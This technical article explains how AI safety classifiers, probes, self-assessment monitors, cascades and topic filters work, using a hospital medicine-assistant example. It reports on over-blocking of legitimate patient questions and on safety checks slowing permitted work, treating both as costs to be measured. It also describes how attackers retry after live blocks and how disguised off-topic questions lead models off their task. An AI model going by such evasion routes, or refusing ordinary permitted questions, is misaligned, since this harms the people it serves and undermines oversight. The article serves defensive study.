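The sigmoid turns this average into an estimated probability of harm, pₜ = σ(mₜ). Suppose the word "lethal" in a leaflet's warning scores 20 while the 15 tokens before it score −3 each. The word alone would get a probability of almost 1, but the average over all 16 tokens is −1.56, which gives 0.17. Harmful instructions usually span many tokens, so their average stays high. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives the newest tokens the most weight, because that requires storing only one number.

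The harder problem is that the labels describe whole exchanges, while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two answers begin with the same 50 tokens about what the blood thinner warfarin does. One continues with advice on blood tests, and the other explains how to poison someone. Only the second exchange is labeled "harmful", but its first 50 tokens are harmless. If training counted every token equally, the probe's target for that opening would be 1 in one exchange and 0 in the other, and a score of 0.5 would minimize its error. That score is too high for a harmless opening. Since one flag stops the rest of the answer, an operator with a low threshold would cut off ordinary explanations of warfarin.

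Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = Σ wₜ · ℓₜ, with wₜ = exp(mₜ / τ) / Σₖ exp(mₖ / τ)

The error at one token, ℓₜ, is −ln pₜ if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − pₜ) if it is harmless. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and are largest at the tokens the probe scores highest. The constant τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favor those tokens. Both sums begin at the sixteenth token, when the first full average is available.

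In a simplified harmful exchange with only two positions, the averaged score might be −4 at the opening and 3 at the harmful part. The opening's loss is 4.02 because the probe scores it as harmless but the exchange is labeled harmful. Its weight is only 0.0009, though, so the total loss is about 0.05. Equal weights would have produced a loss of 2.03 and pushed the probe to raise its score for a harmless opening. If the probe misses the harm and scores both positions at −4, the weights are equal and the loss is 4.02, so training still corrects the miss.

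For a harmless exchange with the same two scores, nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm and the loss is 3.05, twice what equal weights would give. The loss is deliberately severe because one false alarm is enough to block a good answer. Weighting by confidence in either direction would not work as well, because it would penalise a probe for being rightly confident about a harmless opening.

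The team trained such a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about weapons. When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one about three times that size. Leaving out either the averaging or the weighting made it worse. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, which would matter to a hospital. The attacks were recorded beforehand, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe. Anthropic uses it together with a separate classifier, partly because the two make different mistakes.

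Building a probe requires access to the model's activations. A company that rents its answering model usually receives only text, so the hospital would have to persuade its supplier to run a probe.

### Self-assessment by the answering model

The model that answers the user can also assess the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction asking for a safety assessment. The assessment covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused, and it includes a one-sentence explanation.

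This takes little extra computation because the model keeps its intermediate results for the conversation in memory (the KV cache) and does not have to process the text again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the system, puts the added computation at under 2%. According to the article, Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, wrote example assessments with the full rules in its prompt, and Anthropic trained Claude to produce similar ones. A second round of training rewarded Claude for correct flags and categories, and for priority scores close to the stronger model's.

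On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is another language model with a written policy, so the 78% measures agreement with that model and may differ from recall. Suppose 1,000 conversations are truly harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. Self-assessment would catch 624 of those 800, and its true recall would be between 62% and 82%, depending on how many of the other 200 it caught. False positives from the stronger classifier would make the estimate less certain still.

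Training on a stronger model's assessments adds to the problem, because mistakes that the two models share can look like successes. 凤凰网 lists these inherited blind spots among the method's weaknesses. Some evidence does not depend on the stronger model's assessments. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and they expect it to improve with each new model. In a test of four model sizes described by 凤凰网, the smallest flagged about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false positive rate. The method will therefore probably catch few violations for an operator whose answering model is small.

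A 1% false positive rate is also ten times the refusal rate at which Cunningham and colleagues set their blocking classifiers. That rate is easier to accept when a flag only puts a conversation in a queue for review. Anthropic uses self-assessment after the fact. According to 凤凰网, using it as a live block lowered the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what had been blocked and try again.

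### Whether written reasoning improves the verdict

Reasoning guards use more compute than other guards because they write a paragraph before the verdict. A language model writes text in order, so its reasons can affect the verdict only if they come first. Zhang and colleagues list the explanation last among the parts of a self-assessment. If Claude also writes the explanation last, it may help a reviewer but cannot improve the flag.

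*ConsisGuard*, published in May 2026, offers some evidence that reasoning first helps. In detecting harmful questions, the two larger reasoning guards in the comparison averaged F1 scores of 80.8% and 81.6%, while the best guard without reasoning averaged 77.7%. In detecting harmful answers, the reasoning guards led by about three points. But the guards also differed in their training data and underlying models, so reasoning may account for only part of the lead.

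The same paper shows that a guard's verdict can contradict its own reasoning. Some guards described a harmful intent and then answered "safe", and others gave grounds for allowing a text and then answered "unsafe". Wang and colleagues tried to reduce these contradictions in two steps. First, a stronger model wrote reasoning for each training example, and the team kept only examples where the reasoning applied the policy correctly and the verdict followed from it. Then they trained the guard to maintain the same relation between its internal activity while reasoning and while deciding as in the consistent examples. Contradictions became rarer, but the second step raised average F1 on questions only from 81.1% to 81.6%.

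The guard with the most consistent reasoning was not the most accurate, which casts doubt on whether better reasoning caused better verdicts. A variant trained with a standard method for learning from preferences scored higher for consistency, 9.65 against 9.36 on questions, but had a lower F1, 80.7% against 81.6%. Texts with inconsistent reasoning did tend to get worse verdicts, but hard texts could cause both problems. The training data is another reason for doubt, because the stronger model was given the correct verdict before it wrote the reasoning, so the guard learned from justifications of known answers.

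The evidence is consistent with a modest benefit from reasoning, but it does not support treating the written reasons as a faithful record of how the guard reached its verdict. A fairer test would give the same model the same policy and labelled questions, once with reasoning and once without. The hospital could do this in an afternoon with a few hundred questions. It should also check the scores, because after a model has written a paragraph arguing that a question is harmful, the probability it assigns to "unsafe" is often close to 1, so moving the threshold changes few verdicts.

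### A choice for the hospital

The hospital should start with an openly available general model or policy-reading guard, run it on its own servers with the draft policy in the prompt, and ask for a one-word verdict. This is mainly because the policy is unfinished. Pharmacists will soon want to add a ruling on tablets crushed into yoghurt, and they can add it to the prompt and test it the same day. A fine-tuned guard follows someone else's list of harms, which treats medical advice as a hazard, and an encoder would need new examples for each ruling.

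Running the model locally gives the hospital the logits, which some commercial services withhold, and keeps patients' questions from reaching a second company. If the policy and its rulings take up 1,450 tokens and a typical question 50, then 100,000 questions a day come to 150 million tokens. At an assumed 10 cents per million, that is a manageable $15 a day. The main drawback of written reasoning would be the delay, since 200 tokens at 100 tokens a second would add two seconds to every question. The hospital could ask for reasoning only on flagged questions, where a pharmacist might read it, and treat it as a hint.

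Before launch, the pharmacists should label about 1,000 questions, including many from both sides of the disputed lines, and compare the model with at least one ready-made guard. If the guard does clearly better, the hospital should use it for common harms such as violence and keep the general model for medicines.

The choice would change if a national health service adopted the assistant and traffic rose to 50 million questions a day. By the same arithmetic, the cost would be $7,500 a day, and a small encoder would soon save enough to justify training it. By then the pharmacists would have months of labels to train it on. Those should include randomly chosen questions as well as flagged ones, because an encoder trained only on questions the first model flagged would have no examples of the harmful questions that model missed.

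## Where to place classifiers and how to combine them

The hospital has to decide what text to give the classifier. Before the search, the classifier can check only the patient's question. After the search, it can check the answer alone or the answer together with the question.

### Question, answer or both

A question classifier must predict what the answering model will write. Suppose a patient asks about the overdose warnings in the leaflet for sleeping tablets. The model may reply with emergency numbers or repeat the lethal dose. A strict threshold blocks questions that would have received a safe answer, while a loose one allows questions that lead to a harmful answer.

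An answer classifier has the opposite problem, because it sees the model's reply but not the user's question. It has to treat "Yes, that would be enough" the same way whether the user asked if half a glass of water is enough to swallow a tablet or if a dose is enough to kill a relative.

| Text the classifier reads | What it lacks | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | What the model will write | Misses innocent-looking questions with harmful answers; blocks alarming questions with safe answers |
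| Answer only | What the words refer to | Misses short or indirect answers; blocks warnings that mention a danger |
| Question and answer | Other conversations; who is asking | Misses harm spread over several chats |

Separate classifiers for questions and answers can miss harmful exchanges. When Cunningham and colleagues tested such a pair at Anthropic, the question classifier missed harmful requests whose parts each looked harmless, and the answer classifier missed answers whose harmful meaning was clear only beside the question. The team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the question first and then judges the question and answer together, in batches, as the model writes. In human testing, this more than halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities. The team reused its question classifier without special training, but the new setup used about 50% more compute because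 a larger model now read the answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports recall separately for questions and answers on a deliberately difficult test set. In biology, the system caught 87.7% of harmful items when checking the question, 89.7% when checking the answer and 94.8% overall. In cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If "overall" means that either check raised a flag, and the checks' errors were independent, the overall figures would be about 98.7% and 94.9%. The shortfall suggests that harm that is hard to recognise in the question is often hard to recognise in the answer too, particularly in cybersecurity.

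If the hospital can run only one check, an exchange classifier is the better choice. As with a question classifier, it is best to leave the retrieved leaflets out of its prompt.

### Judging an answer before it is finished

Most chat systems stream their answers, showing the text while the model is still writing it. If the operator of such a system checks answers only once they are finished, users can read harmful text before the system withdraws it, as Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference*.

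Checking an answer as it is being written reduces this risk, but the classifier must then judge unfinished text. A guard model trained on complete answers tends to flag harm late because it learned to judge the meaning of the whole text. Li and colleagues instead trained a monitor on about 29,000 exchanges with a label for every word. It reached an F1 above 95%, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, after reading an average of 18% of each answer. The monitor also reads the question, and 99% of the harmful answers in the data followed harmful questions, so the questions probably account for some of the early detection.

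Repeated checking also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a classifier checked a harmless answer 20 times, with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it would stop about 2% of harmless answers. Checks on the same answer tend to agree, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 0.1%. Li and colleagues' system lets the operator choose how many harmful-looking tokens must appear before it stops the answer. A higher number reduces false alarms, but the system then misses more harmful answers and shows more harmful text before it stops the rest.

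Another approach is to predict where an answer is going. Suppose an answer begins, "The easiest way to do this without her noticing is". Nothing in it is harmful yet, but the next words may well be. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier called StreamGuard to score such openings by their likely endings. For each opening in the training data, language models wrote 16 continuations, and a guard model scored each completed answer for harm. StreamGuard was trained to predict the average of those scores. If 12 of the 16 continuations were clearly harmful and the rest clearly harmless, the target would be 0.75.

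The team compared StreamGuard with a streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which learns to find the point where an answer has already become harmful. Both had 8 billion parameters, and the test contained 813 harmful answers:

| Classifier | Flagged on time | Flagged late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

A flag counted as "on time" if it came by the end of the sentence where the harm began, which is a lenient standard because a user could have read nearly all of that sentence by then. Classifying an answer before it is complete also lowers accuracy somewhat. On six other test sets, the version of Qwen3Guard that classifies whole answers averaged an F1 of 83.6%, compared with 80.4% for the streaming version and 81.9% for StreamGuard.

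OpenAI compromises between holding everything back and showing everything at once. In the larger GPT-5.6 models, small classifiers monitor the answering model's activations. If they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream until a separate check decides whether to resume or block the answer. OpenAI kept this arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Only users whose answers look suspicious have to wait, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

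The hospital can avoid most of this. If a typical answer has 200 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second, holding back the whole answer adds about two seconds plus the time for the check. Patients will probably accept that delay. Streaming matters more for a coding assistant that writes for several minutes.

### Cascades and their cost

A cascade saves compute because its first stage, which needs little, checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second classifier that needs more. Face detection software already used cascades in 2001. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) was, by its own account, the first paper to put a probe in front of a language model for monitoring.

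The average cost per exchange is

total cost = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

In a cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of that (0.33 / 0.43).

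The first stage accounts for 77% of the total, so further savings have to come mainly from there. Halving the first stage's contribution would reduce the total from 0.43 to about 0.27, while halving the share escalated would reduce it only to 0.38.

The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because an escalated user gets a second check instead of a refusal, so a weaker model is good enough. Only the 10% of users whose exchanges are escalated may notice a short delay.

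The hospital's single classifier costs $15 a day. If a small encoder screened every question at a twentieth of the cost and escalated 10% of them to that classifier, the total would fall to 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 of the original, or $2.25 a day. The saving would hardly justify the work of training the encoder. For the national service with 50 million questions a day, the same cascade would cut the bill from $7,500 to $1,125 a day.

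### Anthropic's four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, setting the computing cost of the oldest design at 100:

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and separate classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

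Replacing the single exchange classifier with a cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade itself. The team also switched to newer models and made the software more efficient. The updated second-stage classifier alone cut compute threefold, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for everything else. The formula gives a factor of 2.3 for the cascade, so the published figures are only roughly consistent.

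The formula roughly predicts the saving from the last step. The probe itself uses almost no compute, and in the final system it escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43. Measured compute also fell by a factor of eight, from 27.8 to 3.5. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

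In a laboratory test on recorded attacks, a similar arrangement cost one-hundredth as much as running the separate classifier on everything. With 5.5% of real traffic escalated, the figure is closer to one-eighteenth, so operators should estimate that share from their own traffic before they budget for a cascade.

All four systems have low refusal rates, at 730, 380, 360 and 500 per million requests respectively. The final system refuses more requests than the two before it, but it uses much less compute and had the best results in human testing. The four rates are not a controlled comparison, because the systems did not all protect the same Claude model and so handled different traffic. The rates also include any correct refusals.

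Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported for its original classifiers. The drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the table's first row, which is a later implementation of that original design. The smaller drop is probably the fairer measure of what the new design achieved.

### How a cascade loses recall

The second stage of a cascade receives only the exchanges that the first stage escalates, so it cannot correct the first stage's misses. Suppose the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second, on its own, would catch 95%. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, which is lower than the recall of either stage alone.

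The loss is smaller if the two stages miss some of the same exchanges. If the 20 that the first stage misses are all among the 50 that the second would have missed, recall stays at 95%. The true figure is probably between 93% and 95%, because a larger classifier often misses the same harmful exchanges as a small one.

Operators can limit the loss by lowering the first stage's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to escalate the vast majority of recorded attacks. Suppose the hospital raised its first stage's recall from 98% to 99.5% by escalating 20% of questions instead of 10%. If the first stage used a third as much compute per question as the second, total compute would rise from 0.43 to 0.53 of what it would take to run the second stage on every question. If the two stages' errors were independent, overall recall would rise from 93.1% to 94.5%, and the hospital would catch one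 or two more of its 100 harmful questions a day.

In some cascades, the first stage also makes the final decision on the most suspicious items. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on prompts that might ask for help with cyberattacks. A probe scored each prompt. Prompts below a lower threshold passed, those above an upper threshold were flagged, and only the uncertain ones in between went to a Gemini model with written instructions.

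Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was wide. A cascade could also do better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, so Flash must have been replacing some of the probe's correct classifications with wrong ones. The error measure penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, so an operator with other priorities might find that a different share of prompts works best.

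The drawback of the upper threshold is that confident false alarms don't get a second check. Anthropic's cascade instead sends every exchange above the probe's threshold to the second stage.

### Why a probe and a separate model work well together

When Anthropic's probe escalates an exchange, the final verdict still takes the probe's opinion into account. The system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × separate classifier's logit

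Combining several classifiers into one verdict this way makes an ensemble. Suppose the system flags any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives a harmful exchange −1 and the separate classifier gives it 3, the result is 0.8 and the system flags it. If the probe gives a harmless exchange −3 and the classifier gives it 1, the result is −1.2 and the user gets an answer. The average can therefore correct both kinds of error, which moving a threshold cannot do. But it helps only when one classifier is right and confident enough to outweigh the other.

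Suppose a probe and two separate language models each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful exchanges. The two language models read the same text and learned from the same examples, so they might share 70 of their misses, while the probe might share only 30 with either of them. Averaging two classifiers' scores can't catch an exchange that both miss, because if both scores are below 0, the average is too. The pair of language models will therefore miss at least 70 exchanges, while a pair that includes the probe could miss as few as 30.

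These numbers are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern on the recorded attacks they had used to test the probe. The probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. The pair with the probe also let fewer attacks succeed than the two separate classifiers did, and it took less compute to run. The team chose the weights using the same attacks on which it tested the pairs, which inflates the results, but probably not by much, since equal weights did almost as well for the pair with the probe.

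The difference probably arises because the probe uses the answering model's activations, while a separate classifier uses only the text. Both were trained on similar examples, so the training data cannot explain it.

OpenAI applies the same principle to its answering models. It trains their biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two safeguards are less likely to fail on the same request.

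### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also uses a two-stage cascade for biology and cybersecurity, but its first stage is a fast classifier that checks whether a message is related to either subject, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of harm. If the message is related, a language model trained to reason about safety determines which kind of threat the content involves, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. The larger GPT-5.6 models have more than one topic classifier, and a flag from any of them sends the message to the second stage.

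Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm. A question about growing a virus is plainly about biology whether a student or a terrorist asks it, so the first stage does not have to judge how dangerous the answer would be. Using several topic classifiers reduces misses. If two each caught 95% of relevant messages and made independent errors, together they would catch 99.75%. The filter can still miss a harmful request that does not look like biology.

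This design sends every biology question, even the harmless ones, to the expensive second stage. That is affordable for a general assistant, where most conversations are about something else. It would be a poor fit for the hospital, where about 97,000 of the 100,000 daily questions concern medicine. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, the cascade would cost 0.33 + 0.97 = 1.30 times as much as sending every question straight to the second stage.

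## Filtering questions and sources that are off-topic

Besides finding dangerous messages, a topic filter can turn away harmless questions that a service isn't meant to answer, such as the 3,000 the hospital receives each day about homework, football and the like. Whether a question is off-topic depends on the service. A football club's assistant, for example, should answer a question about the offside rule.

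The hospital also gets 30 times as many off-topic questions as harmful ones. With harmful questions, missing one is usually worse than blocking a safe question by mistake. With off-topic questions, the mistaken block is usually worse, because a patient whose question about a dose is blocked may guess the answer, while answering a question about football costs the hospital a fraction of a cent.

A correct answer to an off-topic question could still breach regulations or professional norms. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a user asking for a diagnosis from an assistant meant to explain how to configure a clinical research platform.

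### The GovTech method

Nobody can list every off-topic subject that users might bring up, but Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) found a way to train a filter before launch. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes the method's three steps.

First, the developers define the problem in words. They count a question as off-topic if it falls outside the scope set in the system prompt, the operator's standing instruction to the answering model. They also list awkward cases, such as very short questions and questions in other languages.

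Second, a language model writes system prompts for invented services, and for each prompt it writes some questions that fit and some that don't. The developers vary the subject, length and style, and add random seed words, so that the examples aren't all alike. GPT-4o produced more than 2 million pairs of system prompt and question this way, balanced between on-topic and off-topic.

Third, the developers train a small classifier on the pairs. It takes the system prompt and the question as input, so it learns to judge whether the two fit without having to memorise a list of banned subjects. In principle, the hospital and the football club could use the same classifier with different system prompts.

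Chua and colleagues trained two versions. A cross-encoder reads the system prompt and the question as one text. A bi-encoder first turns each into its own embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then compares them. They tested both on 17,201 pairs held back from training:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 |
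| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic questions | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Comparison with six labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Similarity of untrained embeddings | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The trained classifiers are also fast. On one Tesla T4, an old and modest graphics chip, the cross-encoder handled 1,919 pairs a minute, so it could process the hospital's daily volume in under an hour. GovTech has used its off-topic classifier internally since September 2024.

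The gap between the cross-encoder's precision of 0.99 and GPT-4o mini's 0.95 matters more at the hospital than in the test, because only 3% of the hospital's questions are off-topic, compared with half of the test questions. The test results imply false positive rates of about 1% for the cross-encoder and 5.2% for GPT-4o mini. At those rates, the cross-encoder would wrongly block about 970 of the hospital's 97,000 on-topic questions each day, and GPT-4o mini would block about 5,000.

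Even the better result may not be good enough. The cross-encoder would block 2,970 off-topic questions but also turn away 970 patients, or about one patient for every three off-topic questions. Blocking is worthwhile only if refusing a patient does less than about three times as much harm as answering a question about football, and for a hospital it surely does more. The hospital could set a stricter threshold for blocking, which would let most of those patients through but also more questions about football.

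The filter also catches many harmful requests without being trained to detect harm, because most of them are off-topic for a narrow service. When Chua and colleagues paired the harmful requests in HarmBench with randomly chosen system prompts, the bi-encoder flagged 99% of them and the cross-encoder 83%. The hospital would benefit less, because some harmful requests, such as how to poison someone with heart tablets, are about medicine.

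### Distractions written by people

Language models wrote all the on-topic and off-topic pairs in that test. *CantTalkAboutThis*, an NVIDIA project (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024), suggests that off-topic questions written by people are harder to detect. Language models wrote its 1,080 conversations in nine domains, such as banking and health, and inserted questions meant to lead the assistant off topic. Two experts then wrote five such questions by hand for each of 20 banking conversations.

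The team trained a 43-billion-parameter model on distractions written by GPT-4. It caught 99% of new distractions from GPT-4 but only 75% of those written by the experts, who changed the subject less abruptly. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has just booked a flight to Miami. Asking for a good book is then an obvious change of subject, but asking about the best beaches near Miami sounds like a natural next question. GovTech's recall of 0.99 could well fall similarly with real users.

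The project also tested GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, as a classifier. The model took the whole conversation as input and reasoned step by step about whether the last turn fitted the assistant's task. It flagged 58% of the experts' distracting turns (a recall of 0.58), and 99% of the turns it flagged were distractions (a precision of 0.99).

An operator with such a classifier can trust its flags but can conclude little when it doesn't flag something. That would be a bad result for a safety filter, but it is tolerable for a topic filter, because nearly everyone it turns away really is off-topic and the 42 misses do little harm. The paper also reports that the classifier passed only 96.9% of on-topic turns, which would mean many more false alarms than a precision of 0.99 allows. The pattern is probably real, though, because GPT-4 Turbo showed much the same one when it simply played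 the assistant, with a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.53 and 99.7% of on-topic turns answered, and those figures are consistent with each other.

The project's data is still in use, although GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) treats staying on topic as a general form of moderation in which the operator writes the rules. Adding the topic data to a reasoning guard model's training raised its average F1 on operators' custom policies from 0.871 to 0.893. NVIDIA also used the data to train a 4-billion-parameter guard that accepts an operator's own policy, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026).

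Guards that read their rules from the prompt have partly replaced single-purpose topic classifiers, because an operator can describe the service in the same prompt as the safety rules. Their accuracy depends heavily on the rules. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports that one such guard's F1 score ranged from 0.72 on a policy for a game to 1.00 on a policy for a language-learning service. When the guard wrote out its reasoning, its score on the game policy rose to 0.83, but its score on a film policy fell from 0.86 to 0.73.

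*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) builds a light filter from in-domain questions alone, without inventing off-topic ones, and treats questions that look different as out of scope. The paper warns that such a filter may wrongly reject some groups of users more often than others. A patient who writes in halting English about an unusual illness, for instance, may be more likely to be rejected because both the language and the illness are atypical.

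### Wine at a wedding

Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot, "Can I drink wine at my sister's wedding?" A classifier that reads only this question and the chatbot's system prompt might give the question an off-topic score of 0.85, because it mentions nothing medical. With a threshold of 0.5, the chatbot would refuse to answer.

Suppose the patient's previous message was, "I started metronidazole on Monday, how long do I take it?" Metronidazole is an antibiotic whose leaflets warn against alcohol. With both messages in its input, the classifier might score the wine question at 0.05. The hospital's draft policy allows questions about drinks that a patient should not combine with a medicine. Refusing the wine question could be dangerous, because the patient might conclude that wine is unrelated to the tablets.

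Chua and colleagues left multi-turn conversations to future work, so a filter built exactly as they describe would make this mistake. The hospital could give the classifier the last few messages, as Sreedhar and colleagues did, or have a language model rewrite the question to stand alone, such as "Can I drink wine while taking metronidazole?" The rewritten question would also help the search, which might otherwise return a leaflet on sensible drinking. But the rewriting model can also make mistakes. The question above would be about the wrong person if the antibiotic was for the patient's son.

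Context should not make every question on-topic, either. "What should I say in my speech?" is still off-topic after the message about metronidazole. The hardest case is the wine question with no earlier message. The patient may be taking a medicine and not have thought to mention it, so the assistant would do better to ask than to refuse.

### OffTopicEval

Many operators have no topic filter and rely on the answering model to follow its system prompt. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well that works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments, and ran them on 20 openly available models and six commercial ones.

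Each assistant got 50 on-topic questions in English, plus translations for the open models. The off-topic questions were 3,351 exam questions on subjects such as mathematics. Each came in a plain version and in a disguised one that a language model had reworded to resemble the assistant's usual business. A good assistant accepts the on-topic questions and refuses both versions of the others. These are some of the English results:

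| Model | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Mistral 24B refused more of the disguised questions than the other open models in the table, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones, which is why the first column matters. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors probably do better. Small, cheap models are likely to do worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a light commercial model, refused only 7.9% of plain off-topic questions.

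Answering one off-topic question also made a model more likely to answer the next. Lei and colleagues took disguised off-topic questions that Llama 3.3 had answered as an assistant for a personnel department, and followed each with an undisguised one. Its refusal rate on the undisguised questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. A separate classifier that judges each question on its own avoids this problem, but it lacks the context needed to judge the wine question.

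Lei and colleagues tried two simple remedies, both of which add an instruction after the user's question. One has the model restate the question in its shortest form before responding, which strips away much of the disguise. The other sends the model back to its system prompt. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of on-topic questions accepted and the second is the share of disguised questions refused:

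| Model | No remedy | Restate the question | Return to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% / 4.2% | 91.4% / 37.1% | 98.3% / 85.4% |
| Phi-4 | 95.1% / 27.8% | 90.8% / 75.1% | 84.4% / 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% / 63.4% | 98.4% / 74.5% | 98.2% / 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% / 37.3% | 81.9% / 70.6% | 56.6% / 93.8% |

The reminder improves Llama 3.3 with almost no downside, but it makes Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reject far too many legitimate questions. A hospital with that acceptance rate would turn away about 42,000 patients a day. The effect also varies by language. Reminding Mistral 24B of its system prompt raised its acceptance of English questions from 73% to 80% but cut its acceptance of Hindi questions from 67% to 19%. An operator should therefore test any such instruction on ordinary questions in every language its users write in before testing it on disguised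 off-topic questions, which few patients will ask.

### Retrieved passages that do not answer the question

An on-topic question can still retrieve irrelevant leaflets. When a patient asks about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, the search may also return a passage saying that paracetamol is usually fine with those tablets. The passage is harmless and close to the subject, but the answering model may wrongly apply it to ibuprofen.

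A relevance classifier scores each passage against the question. One version, which *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes, is a language model trained to write "true" if the passage bears on the question and "false" if it does not:

score = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false))

This score has the same form as the harm score calculated from the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". If the ibuprofen passage gets probabilities of 0.72 for "true" and 0.08 for "false", its score is 0.90. If the paracetamol passage gets 0.30 and 0.50, its score is 0.38. The system then keeps the highest-scoring passages, or all those above a cutoff.

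Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured in *The Distracting Effect* how irrelevant passages affect a model's answers when they are not filtered out. They gave a model one irrelevant passage and told it to decline if the passage did not contain the answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answered anyway, and called passages above 0.8 "hard" and those below 0.2 "weak". Then they put each kind next to a passage that did contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B answered 81.1% of questions correctly with the right passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distraction beside it and 75.2% with a hard one. Across seven models, a hard distraction lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points.

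Better search does not remove the problem. Amiraz and colleagues found that when a stronger search system ranks irrelevant passages highly, they are more distracting than those from a weaker system, presumably because a passage must closely resemble an answer for the stronger system to rank it highly.

Some systems use the same comparison to decide whether a question is off-topic. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that rejects a question if its average similarity to the retrieved passages is below 0.3. This method needs no training data, but it can reject a question even when the system has found the answer. For example, if one passage scores 0.8 and nine others score 0.2, the average is only 0.26. Using the highest score instead would avoid that error. Neither method can distinguish a question about football from one about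 a rare medicine that no leaflet covers, which the hospital would want to send to a pharmacist.

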